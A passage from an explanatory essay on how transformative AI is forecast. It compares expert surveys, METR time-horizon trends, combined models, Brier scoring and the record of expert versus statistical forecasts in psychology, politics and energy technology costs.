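# Expert judgment, historical data and statistical models in forecasting transformative AI

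## What is being forecast, and from what information

Forecasting transformative AI means estimating when artificial intelligence will change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and how likely it is to do so at all. Forecasts from academics, think tanks, forecasting platforms and AI companies range from the next few years to the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology. A good deal of it arises because forecasters use similar names for different events, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND.

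### The events forecasters try to date

The term transformative AI comes from the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters who need something measurable often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Karnofsky's definition doesn't require a humanlike machine. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives this as one reason for the term's popularity, since some kinds of AI could transform society without matching human cognition. Other writers use a much lower threshold. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, includes any set of AI technologies that could dramatically reshape social structures or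 the quality of life of social groups.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly use another target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, asking some about HLMI and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", leaving aside tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. FAOL arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The survey's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL, although the two sound like nearly the same event.

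The abbreviation HLMI also has more than one definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey, sets the threshold at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, measured against the median human paid to do each task. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a public survey run by the small forecasting group AI Futures Project, HLMI means being better than humans at every cognitive task. A machine that can't rewire a house could meet this last definition but not the one used by Grace and colleagues.

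Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest term of the lot. The charter of the AI company OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without settling which work counts or how much of it is "most". A tighter version appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). There, AGI is a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. (A footnote on the same page gives a different bar, the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Even careful forecasters find it hard to hold a definition still.)

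Any of these terms can also refer to three dates: when a system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when firms and households start using it; and when, later still, productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states shifts measurably. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

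HLMI and FAOL belong at the beginning of this sequence, and transformative AI at the end. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both HLMI and FAOL, so the RAND review is wrong to describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

Forecasts also depend on the conditions they are made under. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science continues without major disruption. In its own forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Forecasts made under that assumption will tend to give earlier dates than forecasts of what will actually happen.

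### Where the information comes from

An expert judgment is a forecast based on a knowledgeable person's belief rather than on a fixed formula applied to data. Researchers obtain it by elicitation, a set procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than even odds. The figure is approximate because the two medians may belong to different people.

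We have no way to inspect the reasoning behind expert judgment, and two experts may both answer 2050 for contradictory reasons. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting.

Historical series are measurements repeated over time, which a forecaster can extend by a stated rule. The best-known series in AI comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, with faster growth from 2024 on. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

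A series like this is in some ways more solid than an opinion, but it depends on the choice of tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised set of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 and raised the estimated time horizon of an existing model, GPT-5, by 55%. Nobody knows, also, what time horizon, if any, would amount to a transformed economy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the test tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score.

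Mined data are indicators that a computer extracts from large bodies of papers, patents or web text. Gruetzemacher describes bibliometrics, which maps a science through its publications, and tech mining, which applies data-mining methods to patent databases and the internet. One handbook of tech mining proposes nearly 200 indicators. For AI, a simple indicator would be the yearly number of papers on robot manipulation, or the share of AI patents that cite a particular technique. Such counts take little effort to collect and cover an entire field. But Gruetzemacher says a good technology indicator should measure how well the technology functions, apply equally to whatever the technology replaces, and go back far enough to compute historical values. A count of papers may meet the last condition, but it measures research activity, which can be high even while robots still handle objects poorly.

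Many influential forecasts combine expert judgment and historical data in a model. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, includes a version simple enough to work out by hand. It forecasts the arrival date of the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. Because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up, the AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

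Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that present uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, the Automated Coder arrives in roughly 21 months.

The arithmetic is exact, but the inputs depend partly on judgment. For present uplift, Kokotajlo had a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low, and a survey of Anthropic's employees that averaged 4. The employee surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which he lengthened to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt that growth was slower. Using 3.5 months shortens the wait to about 15 months. A combined model therefore depends on the judgment that goes into it, but it makes that judgment explicit, so a critic can change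 one number and see how the result changes.

### Dice, weather and severe uncertainty

A fair die has six equally likely faces, so everyone who knows the die is fair gives each face a probability of one sixth, and a few thousand rolls would confirm it. The chance of rain is harder to estimate because it can't be worked out from symmetry. But meteorologists have cheap computing power, good numerical simulations and widespread sensors, and they know by the next evening whether it rained. After some years, they can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days for which they had forecast a 70% chance.

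Forecasters of transformative AI can rely on neither symmetry nor thousands of days of observations. Gruetzemacher argues that forecasters of any new technology have little past data to draw on, and that broadly capable AI is even harder to forecast because nobody yet knows which architectures might produce it. Sarma and colleagues compare the state of the field to early climate projection or pandemic modeling, where the stakes are high and the relevant events are too rare to provide regular feedback.

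When the evidence does not single out one probability distribution, forecasters face what is called severe uncertainty. One informed person can give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 and another can give it the same chance by 2070, and both can account for every fact they share. If two people disagreed that much about the die, one of them would be making a mistake. Whether forecasters facing severe uncertainty should state single probabilities, ranges or something else is disputed.

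### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only once its question has resolved, meaning that the outcome is known. "Will AI become generally intelligent?" can never resolve to everyone's satisfaction, so forecasters replace it with a question that can. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus write concrete criteria instead. Sarma and colleagues point out that a narrower target is easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

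The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For each question, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some tournaments use a version that adds the penalties for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2.) Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Boris, answer three questions about the coming year.

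| Question | Outcome | Ana | Penalty | Boris | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI model pass a certain exam? | Yes (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Will a certain company release a household robot? | No (0) | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Will parliament pass an AI law? | No (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.18** | | **0.14** |

Boris wins because Ana's one confident miss raised her score more than all his caution raised his. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.25. If the company had released its robot, Ana would have scored 0.05 and Boris 0.20. Three questions are too few to judge a forecaster, because one event can reverse the ranking.

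Because the penalty is based on squared error, Ana minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, her expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected penalty is lowest when *p* = *q*.

Calibration, a narrower idea than accuracy, is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely occur. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score would be 0.21, while a forecaster who knew each day's weather in advance would score 0.

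Many of the forecasts in this field are aggregates, which combine several people's forecasts into one, and the result depends on the rule for combining them. If three people give 10%, 20% and 90%, their median is 20% and their mean is 40%. The AI Futures Project takes the median of each forecaster's median. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls. An expert forecast of "2047" therefore depends partly on the statistical method used to produce it.

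### Why nobody can test the forecasts directly

Transformative AI would happen only once and hasn't happened yet, so no forecast of its arrival has ever been scored. Its arrival would make scoring possible, but by then nobody would need the forecasts, and a single outcome can't show which forecaster read the evidence better. If AI transformed the economy in 2035, for example, a forecaster who had given this a 60% chance would get a squared-error penalty of 0.16 and one who had given it 30% would get 0.49, but the second might still have read the evidence better.

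The most obvious indirect test is to score people on questions about AI that resolve within months. But forecasters who agree about the next year can still disagree widely about the next twenty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with people who expected it later. The group with longer timelines scored slightly better on questions for 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the test did not resolve the disagreement about when HLMI will arrive.

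Intermediate milestones are more relevant, since they are presumed steps toward transformative AI. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of one. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours to allow for a possible acceleration. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she said her forecast had been much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that estimate on its own was weak evidence.

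Experts have also underestimated progress on other milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 33% accuracy on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. A model reached that figure on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. These misses are decent evidence that experts have underestimated how fast benchmark scores rise. They are weaker evidence about when AI will be transformative, because someone who underestimates that pace can still be right that high scores change the economy slowly.

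Forecasters can also turn to other technologies, where decades of predictions have already resolved, for the large number of finished cases that AI can't provide. Gruetzemacher cites studies in which statistical methods beat the alternatives, and in which computers and autonomous systems were among the most predictable fields. But using that record requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Somebody has to judge that transformative AI belongs in the same set as earlier machines, and no score exists for that judgment either.

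## Arguments for and against relying on expert judgment

Forecasting transformative AI requires judgment at other steps besides choosing a reference class. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, called reliance on experts nearly unavoidable in this field, but argued that nobody should expect the experts to do well. The two claims are compatible. People disagree about how much of a forecast, and which parts, to leave to experts.

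### What experts can add to the data

A bank can study thousands of old loans to predict which borrowers will default, but forecasters of transformative AI have no comparable data, because no past case pairs a time horizon, or any other measurement, with an economic transformation that followed it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) lists what a forecasting formula needs, including a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make the formula obsolete. Transformative AI lacks the similar cases and probably the other two. Gruetzemacher notes that forecasters commonly fall back on judgment when history is short or the system is complex.

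The lack of past cases of transformative AI is a reason to ask experts for forecasts, but it also handicaps the experts. No AI researcher has seen AI transform an economy, so the lack of data gives no reason to expect their forecasts to be right.

Data from other technologies can partly make up for a short historical record. Many of the cost series that Farmer and Lafond (2015) used in *How predictable is technological progress?* had only 15 or 20 points, so they pooled 53 technologies and measured how far a simple trend rule would have missed on each. They used the pooled errors to estimate probabilities for the future price of solar panels. But they were forecasting the same quantity they had measured. A forecaster of transformative AI has to infer changes in society from test scores, and the pooled errors don't help with that step.

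Experts may also know of causes that haven't yet shown up in the historical data. In a standard example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because nobody in the original data had one, so any sensible person would override it.

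Experts in AI may know about developments that the historical data don't yet reflect, and these can point toward faster progress. A trend line fitted to METR's measurements up to mid-2024 would have predicted that the time horizon would double about every seven months. A researcher at OpenAI who had seen early versions of o1, a model that the company trained to reason at length before answering, had reason to expect faster growth. Growth since 2024 has been faster, probably in part because of such models.

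But a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question, unlike most reasons for overriding a formula. An insider who hears about a breakthrough or a dead end every month can find a reason to override any forecast. Farmer and Lafond also found that sudden breaks in cost trends were real, but not large or common enough to ruin forecasts that ignored the particular circumstances of each technology. The broken-leg argument supports adjusting a forecast for specific information that others could check, such as the test results of a finished but unreleased model, but it gives little support for adjusting one because of a general feeling that this time is different.

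Someone also has to choose which years' trend to extrapolate, even in a purely statistical forecast. Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 wanted to know when the longest time horizon, then about five hours, would reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That takes log₂(167/5), or about 5.1, doublings. At seven months per doubling, the rate in METR's data from 2019 to 2025, the answer is the end of 2028. At 89 days per doubling, METR's estimate of the rate since 2024, it's the spring of 2027.

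Armstrong and Sotala suggest checking such choices by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, in some respect that the model ignores, and asking whether the model would still have held. They think Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) would hold with little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. They had more doubts about a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts the date of the next economic revolution from the timing of earlier ones, because it contradicts many plausible assumptions about how societies develop. Deciding which assumptions are plausible also takes judgment.

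I know of no good answer to this last argument, in the sense that no forecaster has found a way around it.

However, it only supports letting experts help choose which trend to use, not letting them overrule the result.

### Clinicians against formulas

The case against experts also starts with Meehl, who in a 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies comparing human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical models at predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. According to Kahneman and Klein, the models were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues compiled 136 such comparisons, most of them from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. People who cite these results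 tend to leave out the ties, although a tie still favors the formula when it costs less than a clinician.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) shows that even a crude formula can predict better than experts. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A formula that combined test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college, with weights fitted to past data, reached 0.38. A version that weighted the three measures equally reached 0.48. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the wider pattern of formulas outperforming expert judgment.

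Dawes thought that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. His best evidence came from a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the doctors' coded features did predict survival.

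Inconsistency is a large part of the problem. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the scores. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the clinician. Each formula used only information the clinician also had, but it always gave the same diagnosis for the same scores.

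These findings may not carry over to AI, because the studies concerned tasks with many similar cases and known outcomes. Dawes reported that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 observations per variable before they beat equal weights, so a formula with three variables could require 45 to 60 past transformations. Equal weights need no past outcomes, but they mainly rank cases, such as two applicants to a department, and can't convert computing power, investment and benchmark scores into an arrival year for transformative AI.

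Experts in AI can still divide the work this way, choosing the inputs themselves and combining them by arithmetic, as Kokotajlo did in his calculation for the Automated Coder. The finding about inconsistency also applies to them, since working in AI research doesn't make people immune to it. Grace and colleagues got answers 69 years apart for HLMI and FAOL. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but a gap that large suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers.

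### What Tetlock found about political experts

The popular version of a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock is wrong in several ways. In that version, which appeared in a Journal of Accountancy article, experts forecasting in their own fields were no more accurate than dart-throwing monkeys.

From the mid-1980s, Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book, explains the method. Each question had three possible outcomes. A government might lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election, for example, and the expert divided ten points among the three. The "chimp" was an imaginary forecaster who always gave each outcome one third. (The Journal of Accountancy's figure of 82,361 questions is almost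 exactly three times 28,000, so it probably counts every outcome separately.)

Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert's forecasts were slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Specialists were no more accurate inside their field than outside it. But commentators rarely mention that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose performance Collins calls "truly woeful".

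Accuracy also varied with how experts thought. Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they applied one big idea to every subject, and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. Foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes beat a rule that predicted more of the same, though not by much. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the major finding was overconfidence.

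The economist Bryan Caplan objected, in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), that Tetlock had deliberately asked hard and controversial questions. One of Tetlock's rules was to avoid bothering experts with dumb questions, which are the ones where an expert would most clearly outdo the public. Collins adds that the three ready-made answers helped the chimp by preventing it from predicting, say, growth of a million percent. Both points are fair, but they defend the experts only against the comparison with the chimp. The more-of-the-same rule was tested on the same hard questions and still did better than the experts.

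The study is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI and forecasters who rely on a single idea, but a weaker reason to prefer extrapolation. Predicting more of the same is sensible for inflation. A forecaster who did this for transformative AI would predict every year that it won't arrive that year, and would be wrong in the year it does.

### Whether AI researchers can learn to predict AI

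Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that how well experts perform depends largely on the task. He found real skill among astronomers, livestock judges and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Kahneman and Klein, who had expected to disagree with each other, agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Neonatal intensive care meets both conditions, and some nurses there could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, at first without being able to explain how.

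Armstrong and Sotala drew up a list of ten task properties from this research. The table applies the list to two things an AI researcher might predict.

| Property that helps experts | Benchmark scores next quarter | Date of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The subject holds still | No, methods keep changing | No |
| It concerns things, not behavior | Mostly | Only partly, since firms and governments matter |
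| Experts agree on what they see | Mostly, since scores are public | No, even definitions differ |
| The problem is predictable | Fairly | Unknown |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Yes, with each new model | No |
| Feedback arrives | Within months | Not before the event |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes | For some parts |
| The problem splits into parts | Yes | Yes, but some parts are guesses |
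| Decision aids are common | Yes | More than in 2012 |

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala thought only the tolerance for errors clearly favored forecasters of human-level AI. Timeline models and METR's measurements have since improved the conditions in the last few rows. The row on feedback, which they considered among the most important, has not changed for forecasts of the final date.

Whether forecasters are working in a regular environment depends on what transformative AI still requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning progress that follows from enough money and work, from "insight", meaning new ideas. People predict grind fairly well, but the timing of insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century mathematical conjecture, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will settle a major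 problem of that kind. A larger training run is mostly grind, so a researcher who expects transformative AI from scaling alone is claiming that the environment is regular, and has to show that no new insight is needed.

Experts are getting better feedback on their short-range forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which began in June 2025 and had finished three rounds of questions by that autumn. Panelists can learn from the questions that resolve. But Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-range tasks carry their confidence over to long-range ones, where feedback is sparse and ambiguous. Forecasting next year's benchmark results could therefore make researchers more confident in their forecasts for 2045 without making those forecasts more accurate.

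In the experts' defense, these conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without visible steps. A researcher who writes out her reasoning lets others check each step, even if nobody can score the conclusion. This defense covers forecasts with written arguments, but not a year that someone entered in a survey in half a minute.

### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill in some parts of a job but not others. Auditors, for example, may be expert with accounts receivable but much worse at detecting fraud. Similarly, an AI researcher may know why a training run failed but have no special ability to predict when offices will stop hiring because of AI.

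Forecasting seems to be a skill of its own. In the tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year, more than luck alone would produce, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. In *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, Tetlock and Gardner contrast one superforecaster, a retired hydrologist in Nebraska named Bill Flack, with the columnist Thomas Friedman, whose forecasting record nobody can reconstruct but whose columns are full of good questions. They consider the two complementary. Tetlock likewise told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts pose insightful questions and imagine possible futures but are not very good at forecasting.

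An AI researcher could contribute in the same way, by pointing out that a benchmark is easy to game or that robots still lack some necessary ability, and leave the probabilities to someone with a forecasting record. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on political questions that resolved within months, and Gruetzemacher puts their accuracy on events more than five years away at no better than a coin toss. So neither the researcher nor the superforecaster has a record of forecasting something like the date of transformative AI. Tetlock's older study doesn't show which of them would do better, because, as *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out, nobody had yet identified any skilled amateurs to compare with the experts.

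### What "outside view" means

Forecasters often distinguish between an inside view, which works from the details of the case, and an outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman gives the example of a team he belonged to that was writing a school textbook. The members guessed they needed about two more years. One of them then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years.

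Similar cases are easy to find for textbooks. For AI, people have used the term "outside view" for quite different methods. Armstrong and Sotala define it as collecting examples and claiming that they all follow one underlying trend. They cite the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who saw exponential growth across computing, placed AI in the same category and concluded that AI would grow exponentially too. The extracts in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* describe the outside view as treating even a momentous event as one draw from many possible histories. Others use the term to mean deferring to what most experts believe.

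These methods can give opposite answers. A forecaster who compares AI with every heavily promoted technology will expect little change, since few of them remade society, while one who compares it with trends in computing will expect a great deal. Both can claim to take the outside view and accuse the other of focusing too much on details. Kokotajlo rightly argued in a 2021 essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*, that forecasters should drop the term and name the method they mean, because evidence in favor of reference classes doesn't necessarily support the other methods called by that name. The label also misleads people into equating experts with the inside view and data with the outside view, when an expert can start from a base rate and a statistical model can be built entirely from the details of AI development.

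### Counting the same evidence twice

Experts also use trend data, so averaging an expert's forecast with a trend extrapolation can count the trend twice. Cotra, for example, reached her forecast of 24 hours by adjusting the trend's figure of roughly 20. An analyst who averages the two gets 22, which halves the four-hour adjustment that was Cotra's own contribution. If she had answered 20, the analyst might have taken the match as confirmation and narrowed the error bars without any new evidence.

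Farmer and Lafond list shared information and herding among the sources of expert bias. If a hundred researchers have all read the same METR report, their opinions provide far less information than a hundred independent opinions would.

This objection is valid when expert forecasts and trends are combined carelessly. An analyst can avoid much of the problem by asking each expert what the trend alone implies and why their own forecast differs. The trend in time horizons, in turn, reflects some expert opinion about which abilities matter, because METR's staff used their judgment to decide which tasks were worth measuring.

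### What forecasters gain from their forecasts

Tetlock and Gardner point out that a famous pundit has little reason to enter a forecasting tournament. Everyone expects the pundit to win, so the pundit can at best meet expectations. Television producers prefer a guest who is sure that the eurozone will collapse to one who thinks that it probably won't. Customers for forecasts can be just as indifferent to accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock give the example of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who found as a young wartime statistician that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. The commanding general already knew this but said he needed the forecasts for planning.

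People who forecast AI have different incentives. A company raising money benefits if investors believe AGI is close, and a safety researcher applying for an urgent grant benefits if funders believe it. An academic who fears looking gullible may prefer a later date. Armstrong and Sotala discuss the suspicion that experts like to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead, near enough to make their work important and far enough that they won't be proven wrong during their careers. In the predictions they collected, 34% of the experts' dates fell 16 to 25 years ahead. But so did 39% of the dates from non-experts, most of whom had no research career to protect, so career incentives can't be the whole explanation.

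A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a motive to skew it, and opposing motives may partly cancel out in a mixed group, though not when everyone in the group works for the same industry. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, but they still recommend using expert opinion alongside historical data. For AI, the incentive problem is worst in public statements by people with something to sell, and smaller on panels whose members know their answers will eventually be scored. No panel can offer that check on forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, so readers of those forecasts have to ask who is making them and what they stand to gain.

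## Experts against extrapolation in other technologies

Energy researchers can check their forecasts after a few years, which forecasters of transformative AI can't do. Since at least 2007, research teams have asked engineers and analysts what solar panels, wind farms and other energy technologies will cost, and some of the dates they asked about have now passed. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts and forecasts from four simple statistical models with actual costs in 2019. They covered six technologies that had both expert forecasts and a record of actual costs.

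The experts made their forecasts up to ten years in advance. Meng and colleagues produced the models' forecasts afterwards, by extrapolating from various past years.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

All the models extend a cost curve by one of two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, has cost changing by a fixed percentage every year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the cost after t years and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when a technology gets cheaper. If μ is −0.10, cost falls by just under 10% a year.

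Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of airplane manufacturing, links cost to experience rather than to the calendar:

p = p₁ × Q^ω

Q is the total number of units manufacturers have ever produced, p₁ is the cost of the first unit, and ω is again negative. Every doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^ω.

According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, the cost of battery packs falls by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, so 2^ω is 0.72 and ω is about −0.47. Production has been growing by 60% a year. If cumulative production grows at that rate too, each year multiplies the cost by 1.6^(−0.47), or 0.80. This 20% annual fall is Moore's law with μ at about −0.22. The two rules give different forecasts only if growth changes. If growth slowed to 20% a year, costs would fall by 8% a year under Wright's law but still by 20% under Moore's law.

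Production of most technologies grows fairly smoothly, so the choice between Wright's law and Moore's law often matters little. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found Wright's law the most accurate. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found Wright's law and Moore's law about equally accurate on 51 products. Its Wright's law forecasts also used the true figures for later production, which nobody making a real forecast would have had.

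Forecasters using either rule still have to choose which years to extrapolate, as they do with METR's time horizons. *From Sputnik to Starship*, which applies Wright's law to the cost of reaching orbit, uses growth in payload since 2010 for its main forecast. Forecasters using Wright's law also have to decide whose experience counts. *The structure of technological learning* found that analysts who agreed on the learning rate for equipment that makes hydrogen from water could still get materially different costs, depending on whether they assumed that experience in one region or with one design carries over to others.

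### The models won, but both sides were too pessimistic

Each forecast in the comparison included a range from its 5th to its 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Wider ranges alone could produce that result, but the models' median forecasts were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from CMCC, the Italian climate research center where one of the researchers worked.

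The experts' ranges seem to have been too narrow. Meng and colleagues also compared forecasts for 2030 for ten technologies, and the experts again mostly gave narrower ranges than the models. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, which pools 16 energy elicitations involving 169 experts, describes overconfidence as a persistent problem.

The median forecasts from every method were higher than the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. Models fitted to earlier years couldn't include that change, and the experts mostly didn't anticipate it, although they could have.

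Some experts may have had a social reason for caution. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years. Solar costs had just fallen by that much. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* puts the decline at around 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, which compounds to 80%. In the large models that climate researchers use, the assumed decline was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade. Some of those models also included a floor, set by somebody's judgment, below which costs couldn't fall, and real costs repeatedly fell below it.

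Batteries are an even more embarrassing case. A database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. They reached that price in 2024. (*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites this in arguing for learning curves as the default method, so it is hardly a random example.)

CMCC's release warns against concluding that models beat experts in general. The comparison covers few technologies over a short period, and some of the experts' ranges did include the true cost. Meng and colleagues also chose their models with hindsight, after Moore's and Wright's laws had become popular for doing well on past data, while the experts had no such help. I doubt hindsight explains the whole gap, because rules this simple leave little room for tuning.

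### What wind experts did after they were wrong

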